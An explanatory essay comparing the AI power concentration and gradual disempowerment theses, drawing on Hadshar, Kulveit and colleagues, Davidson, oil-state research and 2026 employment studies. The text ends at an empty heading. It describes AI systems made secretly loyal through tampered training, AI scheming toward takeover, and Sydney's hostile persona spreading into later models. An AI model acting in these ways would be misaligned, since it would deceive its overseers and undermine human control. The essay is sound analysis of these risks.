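# How AI power concentration relates to the gradual disempowerment thesis

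## What the two theses claim

AI power concentration and gradual disempowerment are two accounts of how people could lose power as AI takes over work that people now do. According to the power concentration thesis, a small group ends up with unchecked power over everyone else. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them in each. This can happen without anyone seizing power, and today's owners and rulers might lose influence too.

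Most earlier writing on AI risk dealt with AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own outmanoeuvre people and take control, usually quite suddenly. Neither thesis requires such a takeover. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

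### Power concentration

*Extreme power concentration* is one of the few general statements of the first thesis. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, wrote it for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on. She published it in April 2025 and revised it that December. Hadshar notes that power is already unequal, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Still, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. She worries that AI could concentrate power far more than this, until a handful of people make "all of the important decisions about the future". She describes three ways this could happen.

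The most direct route is deliberate seizure. When the target is a state, researchers call this an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses AI to take power illegitimately with few human helpers. An ordinary coup depends on many people. Some soldiers have to move, others have to stand aside, officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems did much of that work and obeyed one person ahead of the law, the plotters would have to win over far fewer people. A head of state might openly insist on that obedience, or someone might secretly create it by tampering with the systems' training. Hadshar concedes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but argues that AI would remove a protection that has worked so far. She also points out that taking over one government falls short of the power concentration thesis, since no government today makes all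 the important decisions.

Extreme wealth is the second route. The world spends roughly half its GDP, some $50 trillion a year, on human labour, and companies whose AI replaced that labour could collect a large part of the money. Governments that came to depend on taxes from those companies might end up serving them. In a more extreme version, a country or company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than the rest of the world until it owns nearly everything. It would have to start with more than half of world GDP, at least twice the share of any country now, and then give up some gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. Hadshar calls all the economic routes speculative, but the conditions for a government to become dependent on a few rich taxpayers are much easier to meet than those for one country or company to outgrow the rest of the world.

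The third route is the loss of the public's ability to understand events, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. AI companies and governments may hide what they are doing, or change may come too fast to follow. People may rely on AI advisers biased towards the firms that built them, and those with the best systems may run persuasion campaigns against everyone else. Hadshar thinks this route is the least studied and doubts that it would be enough by itself. It matters because nearly everyone, including most of today's elites, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power but can't organise against it without seeing it coming.

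Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for the 80,000 Hours podcast, was sceptical about this part. People have always worried about misinformation, Qureshi said, and a study co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier found that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets and are harder to fool than one might think. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly learn about the world through AI intermediaries, so habits formed around newspapers may not protect them. She allowed that AI could also make the truth easier to find, and that things might turn out fine. Her argument concerns what happens if they don't, and the gap between the tools available to the powerful and to everyone else.

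The routes can reinforce one another. In the profile's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI wins seats on the council that oversees American AI development and supplies the software the council runs on. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one rival could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most of its proposals and filter what its other members read.

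Writers differ on whether such power must be permanent. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires that AI help an actor acquire power, that the actor use that power to disempower the majority, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Hadshar expects extreme concentration to be hard to undo, but in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 18 December 2025, she said she would care about it even if it lasted only ten years. A short-lived AI dictatorship would therefore count under her usage but not under theirs.

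### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the second thesis in January 2025, in a paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguished it from an older worry, associated with the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that AI would concentrate wealth and power among some humans at the expense of others. Their own argument has six claims:

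1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, which at present broadly produce what humans want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep the systems that way. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what humans want.
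4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. Money can buy favourable policy, for example, and favourable policy makes more money.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, humans will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed and protect themselves. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe.

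The argument appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, the conference's format for arguing a view, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim, which describes two supports for what might be called societal alignment, meaning how far an economy, state or culture produces what humans want. The plain-language summary of the ICML version makes a stronger claim, that this alignment has been stable "only because" thriving economies, states and cultures needed human participation. A reader could accept the second claim but doubt the stronger one, because votes and laws might preserve alignment for a long time even without that need. The sixth claim moves from relative disempowerment, in which humans stay comfortable while their share of influence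 shrinks, to absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. To reach the absolute form, Kulveit and colleagues need the extra premises that the loss would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources.

"Gradual" here means slow compared with the standard takeover story, as the commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes. The process need not take generations.

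Both theses would still apply if engineers solved AI alignment in the sense of making AI systems do what their developers or owners want. A would-be dictator needs obedient AI systems, and 80,000 Hours lists fear of disobedient ones among the things that might deter a power grab. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent disempowerment, because the pressure to replace people comes from competition. Managers and officials who keep humans in the work fall behind those who do not.

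### Who rules, how many, and how they got there

Comparisons of the two theses tend to conflate three questions: whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, whether few or many hold it, and whether somebody planned the outcome or it came from emergent dynamics (competition and incentives that produce a result nobody intended).

Hadshar's September 2025 post, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, which grew mostly out of exchanges with Ammann, puts two of these questions on a grid. One axis shows who holds the concentrated power, from AI to humans. The other shows how it becomes concentrated, from power-seeking to emergent dynamics. A human coup and an AI takeover are both at the power-seeking end of the second axis, but at opposite ends of the first. Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums, expects most real scenarios to combine power-seeking with emergent dynamics, and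 sees no obvious reason to prefer one corner of the grid to another.

The grid omits the number of rulers and is based on the assumption that power ends up concentrated somewhere. Hadshar herself notes that gradual disempowerment or an AI takeover might leave most power with a few actors, but that either might instead produce what she calls a power shift, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. She declined to say which outcome was more likely.

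She also separates whether a change is planned from how fast it happens. A quick change is easy to imagine as a plot and a slow one as drift, and she agrees that planning and speed tend to go together, but they don't always. Her test for power-seeking is whether it helps to picture some actor consciously trying to concentrate power. One commenter objected that any system that survives must seek power in some sense, so "emergent" just means a slower kind of power-seeking. Hadshar conceded that her term was vague but kept the test. She was right to keep it, because if every surviving system counts as a power-seeker, the term no longer distinguishes deliberate plots from ordinary competition such as a price war.

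Five cases illustrate the distinctions. The first three adapt Hadshar's examples, and the last two cover the side of the grid where AI rules.

| Case | Who rules | How many | Planned? | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company head whose AIs are secretly loyal | A human | One | Yes | Long preparation, perhaps a sudden end |
| Politicians who dismantle a democracy over ten years | Humans | Few | Yes | Slow |
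| Firms that race to deploy persuasive AI and leave the public confused | Unclear | Unclear | No | Months |
| One AI ruling alone | An AI | One | Depends on the route | Either |
| Millions of AIs running an economy that no human steers | AIs | Many | No | Probably slow |

The power concentration thesis covers both the company head and the politicians, although the company head may seize power overnight and the politicians take a decade. In the interview, Hadshar imagined a chief executive whose firm supplies a government with AI systems that secretly serve the executive. There might never be a visible coup, since the systems could ignore some orders and follow others. The politicians' plan is slow but deliberate, so sorting cases by speed would wrongly class it as gradual disempowerment.

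The persuasion race is harder to classify. No firm wants a confused public, but each deploys its product because its competitors will, and defences against manipulation arrive too late. This makes the process emergent and fast. The scenario explains how most people lost control of events, but not who gained it. If the firms' owners can steer the confused public afterwards, the result is power concentration by Hadshar's third route. If the owners are just as confused, the result looks more like gradual disempowerment, though it happens faster than "gradual" suggests.

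One AI ruling alone is a case of concentrated power, but it falls outside the power concentration thesis as the 80,000 Hours profile defines it, because the profile covers only human rulers. Whether it falls under gradual disempowerment depends on how the AI gained power. An AI that schemed its way to the top is an ordinary AI takeover, while one that ended up in charge because ministries, banks and armies each kept handing over decisions for convenience would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account well. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a broader idea than a power shift, because it describes a process that could leave power with one AI or with many.

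The economy of millions of AIs is the clearest power shift of the five, though it may not look like one from outside. Shareholders could still own the companies and ministers could still hold their offices (formal control) without being able to change what happens (effective control). Something similar can happen to voters under power concentration. Hadshar expects that a country like the United States would probably still hold elections, but biased AI systems would help select the candidates and a few oligarchs would settle the questions that matter. So if familiar institutions survive, that is little evidence of which thesis has come true, or whether either has.

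Some of the researchers who work on gradual disempowerment think the distinction between human and AI rulers is not worth making. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar recalled that they called it a "random, arbitrary line" and said she more or less agreed. She draws the line for "analytical simplicity", to make the problem smaller, and expects much the same dynamics on either side. Her profile gives a somewhat stronger reason, that some dynamics are specific to human actors. Coups are the obvious place to look for these, because a person with obedient machines has motives and plans that investigators can try to uncover, whereas an economy that has gradually slipped from human control may have no plan behind it. The distinction is much less useful for an executive who formally controls a company but approves whatever an AI adviser proposes.

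Ammann, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, prefers to focus on the checks that now limit anyone's power, and regards their erosion as the most important general cause of power concentration. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar sorts those checks into laws and elections, the wide distribution of money and military force, and people's access to information. People plotting to seize power could attack any of these checks, but competition could also erode them without a plot. Either way, she argues, losing one makes the others much easier to lose.

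## The shared mechanism: people lose leverage when their work is not needed

People have leverage over the powerful because they can withhold work, taxes, military service and obedience. This check on power is more basic than laws, elections or widely spread wealth. The AI power concentration and gradual disempowerment theses both argue that states and firms serve people partly because they need them, and that this service will tend to weaken if AI takes over the work for which people are needed. Law, habit and conscience also make governments and employers treat people decently, and automation would not abolish them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of that treatment comes from need.

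### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that in the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These shares overlap because people spend much of what they earn. In such an economy, people mostly produce things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, which they spend on other things. Being needed as workers and customers gives people leverage, which they sometimes use deliberately by going on strike, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they consider harmful.

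If AI does the work, most of the money stops going to workers, so firms have less reason to make what workers would buy. A strike achieves little when software can quickly replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make firms hand over decisions as well, including whom to hire and where to invest. The expectation of automation may also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has less reason to study it, and a firm has less reason to train accountants, so both become more dependent on AI.

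A job gives a worker very little leverage if the employer would barely notice a resignation. People could therefore lose leverage even if they always find some work, as many economists would argue they will. The economists' argument rests on the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better at everything, they would be further ahead in some tasks than in others, so both sides could still gain from trade. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud accepted the principle but argued that employing people might be more trouble than it was worth, just as firms don't want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. Wiblin thought mass unemployment might take quite a while to arrive, but expected AI eventually to do the work for less than it costs to feed a person.

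### The state

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more inclusive. A government that wanted skilled taxpayers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government would have less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies.

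Soldiers and police can refuse to carry out a government's orders or to join a coup, and they may turn on a government that treats them or their families badly enough. Automated forces would weaken both limits on the government, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began. Officials also have influence, because they decide how strictly to apply a rule. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI administrators, if the state could control them, would not take bribes, build private power bases or defy their superiors on principle. Even a well-meaning government would welcome less corruption, but it would also lose officials who might refuse its orders on grounds of conscience.

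Citizens would still have votes, and probably more time for politics. Duvenaud expects many of them to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger basic income would be their only way to get ahead. He thinks this would make politics so unstable that governments would look for ways to shut citizens out. That is a guess about how governments would react. Pensioners in rich democracies are a counterexample, since many live largely on state payments, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. But other people's work still pays for their pensions.

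### Culture and public understanding

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, these have needed people to spread them. This limited the harm they could do, because an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and died out. AI systems could invent ideas and pass them to one another, so a harmful idea might keep spreading despite the damage it did to people.

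The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A prompt of a few lines could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small. People also did much of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them, so the case is weak evidence that culture could continue without people.

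The idea of leverage applies less neatly to culture than to a workplace or an army, since nobody can go on strike against a trend. Wiblin called culture the most original part of the paper and perhaps the hardest to grasp. Its clearest effect on leverage is indirect. People who can't follow events can't easily organise to withhold work or obedience, which resembles Hadshar's third route to concentrated power. Duvenaud points out that people once fought over Wikipedia articles to set the accepted account of a controversy, and that control over how ChatGPT frames it may now matter more. He also suspects that governments would keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave citizens with versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

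### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence, so voters may not restrain the state, and the state may not restrain companies. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that no longer needed workers could use its profits in the same way to defend automation.

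This reply shows that losses can spread, but by the same reasoning, so could repairs. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that things will get worse overall also depends on their claim that incentives push every system in the same direction. Companies resist regulation for profit, states race for advantage, and some people campaign for the acceptance of AI partners because they want to have one. Duvenaud acknowledges that good AI advice would also help people see the danger and coordinate against it, and says it is "not at all clear" which effect would be stronger.

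Redistribution can replace lost wages, but it can also make citizens more dependent on the state. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can spend again, so they recover some influence over what firms produce. But they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A ministry that can delay or reduce the payments has leverage over anyone thinking of joining a protest. The payments may still be far better than the alternative, but they make it much more important that the state remain answerable to its citizens when it has fewer practical reasons to be.

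### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the result would be depends on how far the process goes. In relative disempowerment, people might live well on investments or state payments while AI systems make most economic decisions and a growing part of production serves other AI systems. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing although their cultures are marginal within the states around them.

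In the economy, absolute disempowerment could come from competition for scarce resources. AI-run businesses and human households both need land and energy. If the businesses can pay more, food and housing may become unaffordable for people, even while entertainment and medicines become very cheap. The political equivalent is a state that treats its citizens as a nuisance or a security risk.

The relative form may be hard to notice, because growth and living standards could look excellent throughout. It is also precarious, since people who have already lost their influence would find it difficult to prevent the absolute form. That would follow only if resources became scarce enough and whoever or whatever controlled them were unwilling to set some aside for people.

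### Democracy as a competitive advantage

Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Wiblin made the more general claim that liberal democracy is a recent exception in human history, and that it spread because it made countries richer and stronger. Duvenaud agreed, and added that once people do little useful work, countries that give them a real say will probably be at a disadvantage.

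*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) supports a similar view with older examples. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power then spread more widely. But Drago and Laine also say that states came to care more about their people because of Enlightenment ideas and the wealth that made help affordable. AI would probably increase that wealth. Their account therefore supports the claim that competition helped democracy spread, but leaves open how much of democracy would survive if its competitive advantage disappeared.

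"The Intelligence Curse" describes a world in which there is no longer any incentive to invest in people because AI does the work. Companies first stop hiring juniors, then dismiss staff level by level until only top executives remain. States funded by taxes on AI firms no longer gain financially from educating people. Those who own substantial capital when this happens keep a lasting advantage, and their descendants' status comes from family ties, such as having an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

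This is mostly a story of elite capture, in which most people lose power but some owners, executives or officials keep or gain it. But in what Drago and Laine call their most speculative step, some company boards replace the executives too, and in their worst case humanity goes extinct as competition puts AI power ahead of human prosperity. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the essays' subject as "economic gradual disempowerment" in its profile of Drago, so the label does not distinguish the two theses.

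### The evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine's main analogy is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. If the leverage argument is right, such states should be less democratic than others.

The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that states with higher fuel exports, as a share of GDP, tended to score lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. This held after he allowed for their earlier score, income, Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points.

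Ross also found that exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people than oil, had no such harmful effect. When he accounted for the share of revenue that governments raised through ordinary taxes, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17%. This suggests that untaxed citizens do demand less, though it explains only a small part of the pattern. However, Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used a method that essentially compares each country with its own past.

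In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected mainly that oil states may differ from others in lasting ways that no researcher has measured, and that those differences, rather than oil, may keep them undemocratic. They followed countries over time, using records that went back to 1800, and found no evidence of a resource curse. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only eight of 53 states that relied on resources.

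*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries, so local rulers received little of it. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, whereas in the previous forty years the rates had been almost equal. In the later period, oil's harmful effect on democracy appeared even when each country was compared with itself over time. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, but the timing is what the leverage argument would predict, because oil began to hinder democracy around the time rulers began to collect the money.

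The effect is modest, however. By their estimate, oil accounts for about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the producing countries after 1984. They also cite other studies which found that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic. This supports the fear that AI revenue would help autocrats stay in power, but gives much less support to Duvenaud's prediction that Western democracies would decay.

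Norway is the best-known example of a country that stayed democratic after discovering oil. By then it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. The state now gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its fund for investing the proceeds is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Norway disproves any claim that governments must neglect their people once they have another source of money. It is also less exceptional than it may appear, because oil has no average effect on democracies. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens to pay most of the remaining taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. They have lost part of one kind of leverage, whereas the argument about AI is that people would lose nearly all kinds at once.

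That difference limits every comparison between AI and oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head and long-ruling autocrats, yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes rulers to provide welfare. If they are right, Omanis benefited from leverage that oil had not removed. Automated policing might remove it, so the danger from AI may be greater than the experience of oil states suggests, but for the same reason that experience cannot show how large the danger is.

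### Whether employers already need fewer people

Evidence from 2026 only faintly suggests that the need for workers is falling. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in American payroll records up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

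A Statistics Canada study, however, found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), also of Statistics Canada, found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI.

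Neither country's results show general displacement, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. The disagreement is over why young people are struggling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, and report that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. They also find the declines concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks rather than assist workers, which is some reason to suspect AI is a cause.

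Neither study could settle whether people are losing political leverage. Bargaining power can fall while employment stays high, if employers can credibly threaten to replace anyone who asks for more. Unemployed people can also keep some leverage, because they can still vote and a government may still need their relatives as taxpayers and soldiers. A shift in where states get their money would be a more direct sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for the mix of revenue sources to start resembling an oil state's.

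Even a clear shift of that kind would not show who was gaining power. Oil production employed relatively few people both before and after the 1970s, yet the profits went first to foreign companies and then to governments, and in Equatorial Guinea to the president's small circle. Contracts and expropriation determined who got the money. If AI makes most people's work unnecessary, that would explain why they lose power, but not whether owners, officials or the AI systems gain it.

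## Would the process stop at an elite?

If companies no longer need workers and states no longer need soldiers, most people could lose their leverage, and a human elite, such as shareholders and presidents, might gain it. Many critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect this outcome, called elite capture. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could continue to humanity-wide displacement, in which no group of humans still steers events.

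Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, made the critics' case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He had heard of no gradual disempowerment scenario that leaves all humans without power, does not depend crucially on misaligned AI, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup. He thinks the gradual disempowerment paper helps explain how competition worsens those other dangers, but doubts that it identifies an important separate one. A co-author of that paper objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones, and Davidson qualified his wording.

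Whether the argument needs misaligned AI depends partly on what "misaligned" means. In the comments, Kulveit described a modest standard, under which an aligned AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts among those wants tolerably well. He thinks all humans could still lose power to AI that met this standard. He would agree that his argument needs misaligned AI only if "aligned" meant something like carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity. Davidson replied that even the modest standard would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so they disagree about what would happen as well as about the definition.

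### Owners and their capital

Automation could end wages without taking away anyone's shares. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. Most people own little, so he expects far greater inequality, but he sees no reason for the owners to lose out. If AI systems earned wages, companies could quickly build more of them, and competition would push the wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything they earned above that cost. Competition also wouldn't force owners to give property to their AI systems, since an owner can let AI make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

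A co-author objected that the point about wages would also imply that no company could ever grow, yet some get ahead and stay ahead. Davidson still expected AI wages to end up close to running costs. He was more interested in the suggestion that an AI-run business might make its investment hard to distinguish from its own consumption. If it spent its revenue on computing power that mostly served its own ends, its accounts would show investment, its shareholders would own a larger company, and the tax authority would find little profit to tax.

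Kulveit's main reply was that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why owners would depend on the state more than they do today. Another co-author answered that people who lose their savings but can still work won't starve, but pensioners who lose their pensions might. This answer is good for pensioners but weaker for billionaires, who already don't live on wages.

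Income can also belong to someone in name only. Kulveit's example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs duties around the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in the charges and could spend the money, but the present king can do neither.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gave a modern example of owners missing out. In 2025, ordinary investors could not directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, two leading AI companies, though nobody had set out to exclude them. But one reader of Davidson's post noted that rules limiting who can invest restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that such rules would concentrate wealth among the humans with access, which is again elite capture.

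### Title without control

Two hypothetical cases show the difference between the outcomes. In both, humans hold title to all capital for twenty years. In case A, ownership narrows from millions of people to a few dozen, who can still dismiss managers, shut down AI systems and redirect profits. In case B, ownership stays as widely spread as before, but the owners lose 5% of their remaining effective control each year. Effective control might mean the share of major business decisions that owners could reverse if they tried. They would have about 60% of their original control after ten years and about 36% after twenty.

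| After 20 years | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital to which humans hold title | 100% | 100% |
| Spread of ownership | Much narrower | Unchanged |
| Owners' effective control | 100% | About 36% |

Someone who looked only at ownership statistics would worry about case A and miss case B. The 5% figure is made up, so the example isn't evidence that case B is likely.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting something like case B by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These measures come closer, but they would also count owners who delegate everything and can still take back control. Watching what happens when an owner overrules the system would reveal more.

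### Consumers and culture

AI may come to produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects humans with money to decide what sells. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative material, as some do now. He argues that they would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit replied that economists usually take people's wants as given, but culture largely forms them. He claimed that anonymous account holders in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk has more than ten million times their wealth. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that people ruined by an idea would also lose the influence to spread it.

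Ownership is a weaker safeguard here than it seems. Humans already own the companies that make clickbait, as a co-author pointed out, and competition for attention makes those companies produce more of it. Davidson's argument about status is stronger, but it works only against ideas whose harms appear quickly. The belief that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible might make its holders rich for decades. Davidson agrees that ordinary economic competition would push culture towards that belief even if humans kept their money. He sees this mainly as a reason to worry about handing power to misaligned AI.

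In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepted that human spending would keep some culture friendly to humans. But he feared that this culture would become a small niche beside a much larger and faster one made by machines for other machines, and that the machines could destroy the niche.

### Officials and the state

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power to AI that did what they wanted. They could demand truthful advice, which would include a warning if they were about to lose control. Other citizens might lose almost all their influence to these leaders, but Davidson calls that "gradual power concentration".

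If a government's AI served the institution, Kulveit expected the humans at the top to become rubber stamps, much as British officials do many things in the name of a king who doesn't decide them. He thought the head of a large organisation was often already more its servant than its master. If the AI instead served a particular person, such as the American president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, and he expected the state and its citizens to fight the change.

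Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee their own displacement and change the AI's goals. He added that AI that faithfully served a state should pursue the state's official purposes, including protecting its people.

Kulveit's two possibilities also leave out the arrangement democracies aim for now. Civil servants are supposed to follow the law even when the president would prefer otherwise, and elected representatives can change the law. AI officials could work under the same rule. Legislators would then keep effective control as long as they understood what they were changing. That would be difficult if they relied on the same AI to tell them what the law was.

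### Whether a few leaders could agree to stop

Leaders who controlled their own AI systems might still ruin one another by competing. Davidson thinks they could avoid this. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people would have to agree. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them negotiate. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in bunkers while their AI systems competed, and take control of the resources afterwards.

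A co-author replied that leaders might see the danger and accept it. One of them might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power and let an AI do as it pleased with the estate afterward. Each bargain like this would put pressure on other leaders to make one, because a leader who loses everything this year has no long-term control left to protect. Leaders who preferred to cooperate would still have to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously right way to do that.

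Davidson thought this story still involved misaligned AI, since otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that kept representing the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people might know how to build AI that doesn't seek power and still choose AI that does, because it helps them more in the short term.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that early coordination could prevent the slide. He expects AI to make lasting agreements easier at the same time as human influence declines. Humans can help to write the agreements if they come early, but AI systems may reach later ones without them. Davidson is right that a small group would find it easier to agree, but everyone outside the group would then depend on what it decided.

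### Three conditions for keeping humans in charge

Kulveit and colleagues also shared their paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. One sceptic there named three conditions that made complete human disempowerment look unlikely:

- Developers who want to can stop their AI systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
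- No conflict arises in which risking humanity's destruction seems worthwhile to the people involved.

The sceptic was not certain of the first condition, and put the chance that AI capable of replacing humans would scheme at perhaps 20%. The sceptic agreed that if any of the three conditions failed, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore.

A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions fully breaking down. Manipulation often relies on selective truths and ruthless optimisation, so much of it would continue under a ban on lying. The prospect of war alone could push states into reckless competition. The co-author agreed that AI systems would probably lack legal property rights, but expected them to end up making the decisions anyway because of competition. The co-author expected the property condition to fail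 first.

The co-author added that many shareholders and chief executives already have little idea what their companies are doing. The sceptic accepted this but pointed out that shareholders still get their money and people are happy to buy shares. The sceptic asked how exactly shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop AI from consuming the economy's output while people starved. The co-author had described pressures that might prevent a remedy, but not a plausible series of events that ended with every human group losing. This is a gap in the argument, though a shareholder who keeps receiving dividends could still be in case B.

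### The kings who became figureheads

Duvenaud and Kulveit both use the British monarchy to show that people can keep an office after losing its power. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the monarchy lost power "very gradually", as important decisions moved to Parliament and the free press.

A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that monarchs lost their power through a lot of bloodshed. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied Parliament, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted less power. Revolutionaries in France executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what could happen if they refused. The equivalent with AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and a peaceful surrender in the rest, which is close to the older story of AI takeover.

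The objection is correct that the monarchy is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed. The example still shows that different people can hold formal and effective control for centuries. But the kings lost their power to other people, so their case can't show that power would pass from humans to machines.

The same reader thought persuasion offered a closer parallel. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some kings and aristocrats who read them came to sincerely believe that the people should have more power. AI writers might persuade humans in the same way. But the French court read Voltaire partly because no royalist was as witty, whereas the reader suspected that supporters of human control could produce work about as engaging as the rest even if they funded only 1% of the AI systems producing content. People might then choose the side they found more appealing.

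Duvenaud thinks the English aristocracy may be a better example than the monarchy. Its members owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. No one had to be executed for the aristocracy to decline, but as with the monarchy, the winners were human.

### How much depends on misaligned AI

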